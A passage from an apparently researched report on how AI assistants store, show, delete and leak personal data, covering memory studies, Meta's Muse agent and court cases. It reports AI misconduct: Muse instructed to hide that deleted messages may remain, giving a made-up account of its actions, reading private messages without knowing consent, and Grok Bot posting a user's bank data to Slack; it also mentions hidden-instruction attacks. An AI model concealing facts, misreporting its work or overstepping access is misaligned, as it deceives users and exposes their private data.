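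He assumed that Amazon's disclosures about keeping and using false-wake recordings had been misleading for some time before 2019. But the users had no evidence that they had read those disclosures, so he held that the disclosures could not have caused them any loss. The ruling leaves people who skip the terms bound by what the terms permit but unable to complain that the terms misled them. In May 2026 Amazon was opposing an attempt to revive the claim, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

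People who live with a speaker but did not register it have done better in court. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband set up the Alexa device in their home. Amazon argued that its terms covered everyone who used the device under his account, but the judge held that using an appliance someone else bought does not bind a person to its contract. Tesoriero had consented to Alexa recording her commands, because the device can't work otherwise, but she had not clearly agreed to it recording private conversations with her husband, so that part of her case can go to trial.

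Another man in the case, Michael McNealy, lost his claim because he had bought the device with his wife and authorised her to set it up for both of them. The rights of someone who never registered a speaker can therefore depend on what they said to their partner about it.

Tesoriero's claim covers only recordings made before she sued in 2021. She knew about false wakes by then, and the judge held that she had consented to any later recordings by continuing to live with the speaker and use it.

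## How an assistant's memory is built, shown and deleted

The FTC accused Amazon of deleting the audio of Alexa requests but keeping the text. An assistant with memory can keep a remark in three forms: the original chat, a note the software wrote about it, and a summary that combines it with other remarks. To delete the remark, a user has to remove it from all three.

### One remark, step by step

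Suppose the woman with the bad knee has now seen the specialist. She tells ChatGPT that a scan found osteoarthritis and asks for help with an email to her manager about moving to a desk near the lift.

She could ask for the email without mentioning the diagnosis. But according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as what people type, depending on their plan and region. If she has connected her inbox, the diagnosis may still enter ChatGPT's memory through the specialist's letter.

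The software then decides whether to store the diagnosis, unless she has asked it to remember the diagnosis or has switched memory off. ChatGPT originally wrote a *saved memory*, a short separate note such as "User has osteoarthritis in one knee". In June 2026, the company began moving users to a single summary that the software keeps rewriting, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Since August 2026, Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has saved separate short files on individual topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

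Even if the software writes no note, the chat stays in her history, and the assistant may be able to search it later. The history keeps everything she has typed, word for word, including context that a note can lose, such as the doctor's doubts about the scan.

A month later she asks for ideas for a walking holiday. The software determines whether her knee is relevant and, if so, might suggest flat routes. ChatGPT sometimes lists the chats, files or emails it used for an answer, though OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete.

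An agentic assistant can also include the diagnosis in something that leaves the chat, such as a web search, a booking form or an email. She may be able to approve the email first, but she has to notice the diagnosis in it. Claude's memory is now shared between ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agentic assistant, so a detail from a casual chat can turn up in a work task.

She again decides whether to delete, but she depends on the company to do it. The software makes the choices between her first decision and this last one, within settings that the company picked and she can change.

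### The case for memory

Memory saves people from repeating the same details in every chat. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy so that the flash sets its own exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a long checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recommends a trigger that works with the photographer's camera, housing and flash.

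Health details can be among the most useful things for an assistant to remember. Someone with a chronic illness may not want to describe it every time she asks about food or travel. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can take into account when it suggests recipes. Remembering the allergy would also help a user who forgot to mention it.

Memories can also go out of date. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has come home from Singapore asks for a takeaway and gets a list of restaurants there. The new system is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. In OpenAI's own tests, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and recall of facts from 67.9% to 82.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

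That is a big improvement, but about a quarter of the time-sensitive test questions still get a wrong answer. Such a mistake matters more for a diagnosis than for a takeaway. If a second doctor rules out osteoarthritis, an assistant that misses the change could keep giving the woman advice for a condition she doesn't have.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, published in February 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on which remarks an assistant saves. The researchers recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their ChatGPT data through the GDPR's right of access and donated it. Of these, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in all, and ChatGPT apparently created 96% of them without being asked.

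It was fairly selective. The conversations that produced these memories contained 22,971 prompts, so about one prompt in eleven led to a memory.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label what the memories contained. Of the memories, 28% contained personal data and 7% contained special-category data, most often about health. Of the people with memories, 91% had at least one containing personal data, 54% had at least one containing special-category data and 35% had at least one about their health.

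The 28% figure probably understates how many of the 2,050 memories the GDPR covers, because a note in someone's account relates to that person even if it only records which camera they own. Nearly all of the memories were arguably personal data, so the figure is better understood as the share that GPT-4o labelled personal from the text alone. Those labels were also rough. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 memories, their labels matched GPT-4o's only 74% of the time.

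About 52% of the memories had psychological content, meaning they recorded what someone wanted, felt, believed or intended. One type of entry described a user's fear of failure, particularly over career decisions. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o much more often on these labels, 93% of the time. But the category is broad, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that half of the memories were intimate. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological memories recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference or goal, and only 14% recorded an emotion.

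The memories were generally faithful to what people had said. On average, 84% of the words in each memory also appeared somewhere in the user's chats or earlier memories, and 47% appeared in the message that had triggered the memory. In its headline figure, the paper reports the 84% as the share of memories that were grounded in the user's words, but a false memory can easily reuse words the user wrote.

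In a more informative test, GPT-4o checked whether each memory followed from the user's history. It classified 77% of the memories as stated by the user, directly or in other words, and another 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, though some of those probably came from uploaded files that it couldn't see. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana, which was a reasonable guess but not something the user had said.

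To take part, participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so they were not typical users and had given ChatGPT more to remember than an occasional user would.

### Sensitive details that nobody asked it to save

OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, another help page, says the company has trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless users explicitly ask. This is hard to reconcile with the donated data. If 7% of the 2,050 memories contained special-category data, about 143 did, but only 84 memories of any kind followed a detectable request. Even if all 84 had been sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories without being asked.

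Some of the 60 may be labelling mistakes, and others may have followed indirect requests. Training also makes a behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. But a user who took the assurance literally would expect a number close to zero.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026) looked for health information in a larger set of donated data from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of 7,051 memory updates from 766 users, 95.4% followed no detectable request. The researchers searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings. Finding nearly the same share in different countries and languages makes the earlier result more convincing, although both studies identified requests by recognising particular phrases.

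The health study classified 41% of the updates as containing health information, which is probably too many. About 62% of those were details such as age, gender or occupation, which people had given as background to a health question. Meta's Llama 3.3, which did the classifying, also gave 82% of all updates a score reserved for text with no personal health data. If those scores are right, at most 18% contained any. Only 260 updates, under 4%, fell into the categories for symptoms and for stigmatised conditions, which include mental illness, sexual health and drug use.

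The researchers argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent "diagnostic traits". This can happen, as in one memory they cite, which recorded a user's persistent dry cough and slight evening fever, symptoms that could have cleared up within days. But their figures don't suggest that ChatGPT picked out such details for storage. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in people's chats but only 4% of those in memory, while the share for stigmatised conditions fell from 8% to 5%. OpenAI's training may therefore have had some effect, though it didn't keep out all sensitive details.

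OpenAI also says that ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a memory, but the notice did not always appear in the researchers' own tests.

Both studies describe the older list of saved memories, which was no longer the default by September 2026. As far as the researchers could tell, the data that users can download from ChatGPT no longer includes their memories. If so, nobody can use donated data to check the new summaries in the same way.

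### What five assistants stored and what they showed

Another way to study memory is to give an assistant invented details and see what it recalls. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this for *FORGETMENOT* in June and July 2026, using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people, each with 83 personal details, including a blood type, a passport number and a history of drug use. The tests took about 3,800 chat sessions, most of them spent questioning the assistants.

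Jarin and colleagues gave their invented users plausible but unusual details, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, so that the assistant would be unlikely to guess them. If a user's favourite food were pizza, an assistant that answered "pizza" may have remembered it or may have guessed, since many people like pizza. For identity numbers, the researchers picked random digits in a realistic format. An assistant that gives the right nine-digit number has almost certainly stored it, because general knowledge would not help.

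This works less well for details with only a few possible values, such as gender or marital status. Asking the same questions on accounts without any of the details would have shown how often each assistant guessed right, but Jarin and colleagues don't report doing this.

The researchers gave each assistant the details in two ways. In some accounts, the invented user mentioned them during ordinary chats without asking the assistant to remember anything. In others, the user pasted in a text, such as an email, that happened to contain a word like "remember", and asked for help with it, such as a summary.

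The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They looked in the memory settings, asked each assistant what it remembered in general, and asked about every detail separately. They counted a detail as stored if they found it by any of these methods.

| Assistant | Visible in settings, after ordinary chats | Found by specific questions, after ordinary chats | Found by any method, after ordinary chats | Found by any method, after pasted text |
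|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 59% | 47% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 40% | 65% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 34% | 45% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 31% | 47% |

(Replika's totals follow from the averages in the paper.)

ChatGPT stored the most by far, including 91% of the health details. Claude stored the fewest details, but these included every financial one.

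Jarin and colleagues found that, on average, the assistants' settings showed 21% of the details, while specific questions recovered 42%. Users could therefore see about half of what the questions recovered. The paper reports that users could see about 20% less than the assistants had stored, but that figure is a difference in percentage points and makes the gap sound smaller than it was. Products also differed widely. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details, while Claude's settings showed as many as specific questions recovered.

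Asking an assistant what it remembers is not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT this general question, it gave only 31% of the details. In one test, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth, then revealed it in response to a differently worded prompt.

Some of the extra details may have come from chats that the companies had not finished deleting. Summaries also leave things out by design, and OpenAI acknowledges that its memory summary may omit details. The gap therefore doesn't prove that companies keep a secret second memory. Whatever the reason for it, someone who reads the summary may not learn everything the assistant could reveal about her.

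Software can easily mistake words in pasted text for an instruction. People often paste emails into assistants, and an email may contain a reminder meant for a colleague, not the assistant. When the pasted text contained a word like "remember", Copilot stored 65% of the details, up from 40% after ordinary chats. Claude stored half of the identifiers, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, though it had stored none after ordinary chats. Replika stored less than it had after ordinary chats.

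### From memory into an email

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether a stored detail could reach someone outside the chat. They used Gemini because it was the only assistant that would send an email without help. They left its memory on, used accounts that had received the pasted texts, and checked the emails that arrived. A detail counted as a leak if it was in the email but had not come up in the chat that produced it.

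Gemini leaked the detail in 31.9% of the tests and leaked 59 of the 83 details (71%) at least once. The emails revealed a home address, heavy drinking and an emergency operation after a miscarriage. Gemini leaked only about 10% of identifiers.

Each test was designed to draw out a particular detail, and Jarin and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept, so the results don't mean that a third of Gemini's ordinary emails contain something private. But they do show that a detail can go from an old chat to a stranger's inbox without the user typing it again. The woman with the bad knee might tell her assistant about the diagnosis in March and ask it to email a colleague in June. The email could include the diagnosis even if she was careful about what she typed in June.

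### What was left after deletion

In their last test, Jarin and colleagues deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail again. The table shows how often the assistants answered correctly.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats: memories kept | Ordinary chats: memories deleted | Pasted text: memories kept | Pasted text: memories deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
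| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

These percentages count every answer, so they are lower than the shares of details stored, for which one correct answer was enough.

Deletion removed most of what Claude and Gemini could recall. It removed much less from ChatGPT, which still answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly. Some of those answers could have been guesses, but ChatGPT also recalled a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, a break with the user's parents and the approval of a work visa. Replika still revealed details about mental health and self-harm.

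In Copilot, deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted texts. These results come from only two invented people, so a single deletion that failed or ran slowly could explain the difference. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how well Copilot usually deletes things.

The tests also don't show whether deletion failed or was just slow. OpenAI warns that deletion takes time. If a user stops ChatGPT from drawing on past chats, the company schedules what it remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. A second round of questions a month later would have shown whether the details ever disappeared. OpenAI was also moving free accounts to its new memory system during those months. The researchers deleted the chats and the list of saved memories, but if an account also had a separate summary, it might have remained.

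### What the companies let users control

Since these tests, Anthropic has changed Claude so that by default it no longer stores sensitive information on topics such as health, religion and politics. It never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page from November 2026, adds financial account numbers to the list of things Claude never stores. The results from June and July may overstate what Claude stores now, but nobody has published a repeat of the tests.

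| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | A summary that may omit details or, for some users, a list of saved memories | A list of topics that the user can open and edit |
| Health and other sensitive topics | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | Stored only if the user turns this on |
| Deleting a chat | May leave a separate memory drawn from it | Leaves the memories drawn from it |
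| Switching memory off | Leaves past chats in place | Either keeps the memories unused or deletes them all |
| Having one chat without memory | Start a temporary chat without personalisation | Start an incognito chat, or switch memory off for that chat |

Users who let Claude store sensitive topics get a notice each time it does so, which gives them a chance to object straight away. But The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the journalist David Gewirtz criticized the notices, saying that someone who wants help with a problem may not be reassured by a warning every time they discuss it.

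Gemini users can add or remove information themselves. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to enter something for Gemini to remember. Users can also review their prompts, delete their activity and stop Google from keeping it. But when Jarin and colleagues tried to use the memory page mentioned in Google's instructions, their accounts had no option to delete memories.

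Users can also avoid creating a memory about themselves in the first place. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* introduces a tool that rewords a prompt before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 prompts, nearly all the new versions revealed less about the user, and the researchers judged about nine in ten of the answers to be just as useful. However, the assistant can't tailor later answers to information it never received.

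If the woman with the bad knee has already told ChatGPT about her diagnosis, the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up but doesn't delete it. To delete it, she has to remove it from the summary and any saved memories, and delete every chat and file that contains it, including archived chats. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. If the specialist's letter is in her inbox, she also has to delete the letter or disconnect Gmail. Disconnecting Gmail does not delete past chats that used her emails.

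## What changes when one company holds many kinds of data

If the woman with the bad knee connects her calendar, email and bank account to an assistant that already has her diagnosis, the company that runs the assistant can combine facts that her clinic and bank hold separately.

### How ordinary facts identify a person

Combining facts can reveal whom a record is about even if the record doesn't include a name. A town of 10,000 people, half of them women, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 80, has about 29,200 possible birth dates (80 × 365). On average, about 0.17 other women share any given woman's full birth date (5,000 ÷ 29,200).

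| What someone knows about her | Women in the town who match, including her |
|---|---|
| Her sex | 5,000 |
| Her sex and year of birth | About 63 |
| Her sex and full birth date | About 1.2 |

A woman in the town has about an 84% chance of being the only woman there with her birth date, so her sex and birth date usually identify her. In a real town the chance would be a little lower, because more people are 40 than 90, and some women have a twin sister living nearby.

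In a city of a million, about 17 other women would share her birth date, so a stranger couldn't tell whose record it was. But if the record also shows a visit to a knee specialist, and only one woman in 100 has made one this year, the expected number of other matches falls back to 0.17. This assumes the facts are unrelated. If she is 75, many women with her birth date may have bad knees too, so the visit narrows the search less.

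An assistant could find her birth date on an insurance form, her town in her location data and the specialist in her calendar. Companies often promise to remove names from data before they use it more widely. Removing her name protects her if they keep only a total, such as how many users asked about knee pain, but protects her much less if they keep her other details together in one record.

### How Muse stores people's data

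Muse, Meta's AI agent, is the best-documented assistant that combines many kinds of data. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or WhatsApp, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a technical account by a Meta vice president, describes connectors to email, Instagram, Facebook and systems in a user's car or home. If Meta hasn't built a connector for a service, Muse can often write one itself, so the kinds of data it can reach have no fixed limit.

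Each user gets a *virtual machine*, a separate computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. It stores the user's data and the logins for connected services. Muse can use a password without seeing it. Muse sends limited data out of the machine to run the language model and to report on how the system is working. A second program on the machine, Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet.

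The virtual machines keep users' data separate, but each machine brings together everything one user has connected, because Muse needs to combine it to be useful. Meta has promised a confidential version before the end of 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can technically access data in the ordinary version, whatever its policies allow. Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, but Muse still collects the data.

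### Files on people who don't use Muse

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates files on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The files record how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night.

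People who have never used Muse can appear in these files. If ten of a woman's friends use it, ten virtual machines might each hold a file about her, and she has no Muse settings that would let her see or correct them.

Muse also has instructions to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to notice which prompts they act on. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. A company could use that kind of information to remind someone to do her knee exercises or to sell her something, although Meta says it doesn't share Muse data with its advertising system.

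Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It replied that Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share". A user chooses to connect her inbox, but she probably doesn't choose which friends' emails to share, and her friends don't get a choice.

Muse agents are also instructed to teach each other through "shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. Meta says it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly from one virtual machine to another. A lesson that reminders work best in the evening identifies nobody, but one that included a user's town, birth date and illness could identify her even without her name. TIME reported no lessons that combined such details. In its launch statement, Meta offers an opt-out from model training but doesn't mention the lessons.

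Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the original message containing it may remain. The instructions also include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". A user who asked Muse to forget her diagnosis could easily think it was gone.

Meta deserves some credit for letting people read and export these files. Outsiders can examine them much more closely than the memories of Gemini or Copilot, which Jarin and colleagues could not see in the settings.

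### The dispute over private messages

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, reported that the AI agent Muse had read private messages on his Mac without permission. Meta denied it. *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the dispute in detail.

The argument was about Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read almost everything on the computer. Aten said the setting was off when Muse read his messages. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that Muse can't read messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate messages connector. David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, added that the Mac asks the user to confirm the setting and that even a bug in Muse could not get around this protection.

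Reece (2026), a software developer, tested the claim in *Muse privacy and trust* by adding code to his own Mac app that tried to read the database of Apple's Messages app. The Mac blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another app that already had Full Disk Access, but the Mac displayed a warning that he thought Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably had not read the database without permission. He also noted that Muse's first explanation of what it had done was made up, so its account does not help settle the question.

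Reece tested two ways of reaching the Messages database, but there are also ways to read messages without opening a database. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reuters obtained more than two dozen internal posts in November in which Meta employees described problems with Muse. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to reply to her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not knowingly given it access.

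Reuters then repeated this with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages in notifications, which a Meta employee had found it had permission to read by default. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

This shows that Muse could reach private messages on a Mac without Full Disk Access. Signal's encryption didn't prevent this, because it protects messages on their way between phones, and Muse read them after they arrived. The evidence doesn't show how Muse got access to Aten's messages, or whether he had unknowingly allowed it.

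In other posts, staff worried that Muse was mixing up people's accounts. In a chat about fishing weather, it told one employee that "your Capital One balance is $2722.58". It offered to message a seller for another employee, in a conversation that the employee said was not theirs. Reuters couldn't establish whether the information belonged to other users or was made up.

A member of Meta's AI team thought Muse was inventing messages because its built-in prompts push it to engage people between sessions. Meta called the incidents isolated and said many were inventions, a problem it had since fixed. Invention may well explain the bank balance, but not how Muse read real Signal messages in Reuters' tests. By then people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and a few dozen posts by employees don't show how often ordinary users had similar problems.

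Like Meta's assistant, ChatGPT can read a Mac's messages if the user grants it Full Disk Access, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI says ChatGPT reads them only when a request requires it, and that the resulting conversations stay on the user's computer by default. On 2 October Apple said it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant, because the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable. Apple named no company in the statement, which Gruber (2026) quotes in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, but warned that such access can also expose the people a user writes to.

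### One store or ten?

Putting data in one place can make a breach less likely but more damaging. Suppose ten companies each hold one kind of data about the woman with the bad knee, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. The chance that at least one has a breach that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If one company with the same risk held all ten kinds, the chance would be only 2%, but a breach would expose all of them.

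Breaches expose an average of 0.2 kinds of data a year in both cases. If harm added up, she would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. The result changes if harm grows with the square of the number of kinds exposed, the illustrative assumption also used for connectors.

| | Ten separate stores | One combined store |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 18% | 2% |
| Kinds of data exposed per breach | 1 | 10 |
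| Expected yearly harm if harm adds up | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected yearly harm if it grows with the square | 0.236 | 2.0 |

The combined store's 2.0 is a 2% chance of a harm of 100. The ten separate stores' 0.236 is the average of the squared number of breached stores, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean: (10 × 0.02 × 0.98) + 0.2². It is slightly above 0.2 because a thief could combine the data from two stores breached in the same year. To do no more expected harm than the ten stores, the combined store would have to cut its yearly risk from 2% to about 0.24%, or from one breach every 50 years to one every 420 or so.

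This comparison assumes that breaches at the ten companies are unrelated. But someone who gets into her email can often reset her other passwords. If the yearly chance of a thief reaching all ten accounts this way were 1%, the expected harm from separate stores would rise to about 1.2, and the combined store would have to cut its risk only to about 1.2%.

But an assistant usually doesn't replace the ten stores. Her bank and clinic still keep their records after she connects them, so the assistant becomes an eleventh store with copies from the other ten. With a 2% risk at every company, connecting everything raises the expected harm from 0.236 to about 2.2. Even if the assistant's risk were only 0.24%, the expected harm would roughly double, to 0.47. Better security makes the increase smaller, but the expected harm can fall below 0.236 only if the assistant also keeps data away from others,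 as Muse does with single-use card numbers.

The main reply to worries about concentration is that large companies protect data much better than small ones, which is plausible. Meta pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for finding the most serious flaws in Muse. A small clinic could hardly afford to do the same for its patient records. Because each Muse user has a separate virtual machine, someone who breaks into one should get only that user's data.

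Meta's preparations for launching Muse give some support to both sides. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that engineers had found several serious flaws in the weeks before launch. According to a source at Meta, at least one could have let an ordinary user break out of a virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases. The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and several security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it, a response few smaller companies could have staffed.

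However, the work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and, according to an internal post, lasted a "handful of weeks". Some of it therefore seems to have continued after people started connecting their accounts. The source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers thought a massive breach was inevitable. This is one anonymous person's account of what colleagues expected, so it is weak evidence of how likely a breach is. Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

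Some of the flaws were in Linux software that Meta uses to run the virtual machines. A large company may fix such a flaw faster than a small one, but if it misses the flaw, the same attack could work on the machines of millions of users.

Nobody can calculate Muse's yearly risk of a breach from three months of use. Even ten years without a breach would do little to show that the risk was as low as 0.24%, because a company with a 2% yearly risk has an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one.

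### Using conversations for advertising

A company can also use the data it holds without any breach. Meta doesn't share conversations from its assistant Muse with its advertising systems, but since December 2025 it has used conversations with Meta AI, its older chatbot, to choose ads on its other services. Roytburg reported that Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users across Meta's apps in October 2025. Someone who asks Meta AI for help with a family holiday may then see hotel ads and travel videos on Facebook or Instagram. Meta said no ads would appear inside the conversations themselves.

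A question to Meta AI about a holiday reveals little by itself, but Meta can combine it with what the person likes, whom she knows and what she has looked at elsewhere. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares the old and new versions of Facebook's privacy policy. The new version covers people's prompts, Meta AI's answers and what other people tell Meta AI about a user. It allows Meta to use all this for ads in other companies' apps as well as its own. So a woman who asks Meta AI how to help someone with osteoarthritis could add to what Meta knows about her sister, who has a bad knee.

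Advertising lets people use an assistant without paying for it, and some would rather see ads for hotels at their destination than random ads. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Roytburg interviewed, worries that Meta's chatbot might begin to nudge people into disclosing more, since that information is now worth money to the company. She did not say that Meta was already doing this.

Muse contains no ads, but Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce in it, according to Axios. If Meta took a commission on purchases, for example, it would have a reason to favor some shops over others when Muse buys things for people. Meta has promised not to share Muse data with its advertising systems, but it could change that policy. When it changed the rules for Meta AI, it gave users ten weeks' notice and no way to opt out.

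### Courts, police and new owners

Other people can demand the data too. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. The order covered free accounts and most personal paid ones. OpenAI objected that the order would invade users' privacy, but had to keep preserving new conversations until late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

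Courts have good reason to order companies to keep records during a lawsuit, because a company that kept deleting them could destroy evidence against itself. But the people who wrote these conversations were not involved in the case. Someone who deleted a chat about her health in June 2025, expecting it to disappear within 30 days, could not make OpenAI delete it by then. Removing names also protects her less in a long conversation than in a short one, because a long one is likely to contain more facts that could identify her.

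Police can ask for records as well. The Facebook policy that Naidu examined allows Meta to use AI interactions for purposes that include sharing information with law enforcement. Investigators who want the messages, movements and payments of someone without an assistant usually have to go to several companies, each of which can object. If the person has connected everything to one assistant, a single demand might be enough. A large company may have better lawyers to resist an improper demand than a small clinic has, but if it gives in, investigators can get much more.

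A company may also pass the data to a new owner. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held data on about 15 million customers. It sold its business, including the data, for $305 million to a nonprofit led by one of 23andMe's founders, which promised to follow the existing privacy policies. Customers could delete their data before the sale, but they had no say in who bought it. Meta and Google are very unlikely to go bankrupt soon. The risk is greater for people who give an AI start-up access to their inbox and bank account, since start-ups often fail or sell themselves to a larger company.

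### The cost of leaving

A user who dislikes any of this can switch to another assistant, and the risk of losing her gives the company a reason to treat her well. That reason is weaker if switching is hard. Connectors are easy to replace, because her email is still in Gmail and she can connect it to another assistant in a few steps. Memory is harder to replace, because the old assistant built it up over months of conversation.

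The essay *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces a shift in how companies market AI memory. In 2024 OpenAI said memory would save people from repeating information. By April 2025 the head of Microsoft AI wrote that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who ...". If memory is as useful as companies say, a rival has to be good enough to make up for losing it, and better still the longer someone has stayed. The company can then more easily change its terms, as Amazon did when it withdrew local processing from people who had already bought its speakers.

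In March 2026 Google released a tool that makes it easier to leave another AI assistant for Gemini. The user copies a prompt from Gemini and gives it to her old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about her. She then pastes the answer into Gemini and clicks a button to add it. In Google's demonstration, the old assistant describes its answer as "a durable synthesis" of the user's stored memories.

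The tool can only move what the old assistant outputs, which may leave out much of the assistant's stored data. It could also carry over mistakes, such as an outdated diagnosis. Gaertner points out that such a log contains more of the software's interpretations of what people meant than of what they said.

Importing a memory also doesn't delete the original. The table shows how many companies might have copies of a Gmail user's messages as she tries different assistants.

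| What she does | Companies that may have her email |
|---|---|
| Uses Gmail without an assistant | 1 (Google) |
| Connects Gmail to Gemini | 1 (Google) |
| Connects Gmail to ChatGPT instead | 2 (Google and OpenAI) |
| Then switches from ChatGPT to Muse and deletes nothing | 3 (Google, OpenAI and Meta) |

PolitiFact notes that Google's Gemini Deep Research can read Gmail, Drive and Chat if the user gives permission. Google already holds this data, but the permission lets it combine more of it. If the user chooses a rival's assistant instead, another company also gets the data, and Google still holds as much as before.

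An assistant that can see both a person's calendar and their bank account is more useful than one limited to either, so each rival has a reason to ask for everything. Competition would reduce concentration if people split their data between assistants, but someone who tries three in turn, connects everything to each and deletes nothing could leave behind three nearly complete copies. If each copy has a 2% yearly risk of a breach, the chance that at least one is exposed in a given year is 5.9%.

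ChatGPT has passed a billion weekly users and Meta AI a billion monthly users, which suggests that a few companies already hold data about very large numbers of people. These figures can't be turned into market shares, because they cover different periods and Meta's includes people who use the chatbot inside Facebook or Instagram. They also don't measure how many accounts people have connected to the assistants. No single company has the whole market, but many people probably use both assistants, in which case each company has its own record of them.

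People who switch assistants can limit the number of copies of their data by disconnecting their accounts and deleting their chats and memories before they leave. But deletion may be slow or incomplete, as Jarin and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

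## How an assistant's data leaks or is stolen

Even someone who deletes her old chats and never switches assistants can lose control of her data in four main ways. The assistant can send true information to the wrong person. An outsider can hide instructions in something the assistant reads. A thief can get a login. The company that runs the assistant can leave data exposed or keep it after the user thinks it is gone.

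The table shows what each would mean for the woman with the bad knee.

| Route | What must go wrong | Who can notice | How far the damage spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own error | It misjudges who should see her diagnosis | She or the recipient, if they read the message | Usually one message and its readers |
| Hostile content | It follows instructions hidden in an email or web page | Often nobody, because the assistant seems to work normally | Whatever it can read, for each user who receives the same content |
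| Stolen access | A thief gets her password or the key to a connector | She or her bank, if the activity looks unusual | Every account the assistant can reach |
| Provider failure | The company exposes its records, suffers a break-in or keeps copies | The company, a researcher or a journalist, but seldom the user | Up to all of the company's users |

### The wrong audience

In October 2026 an AI assistant leaked its user's bank data, though nobody had stolen it. Shane Mac, a technology chief executive, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an agentic assistant, which then posted his balances and spending in Slack, his company's chat service, where his staff could read them (Ancell, 2026, *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*).

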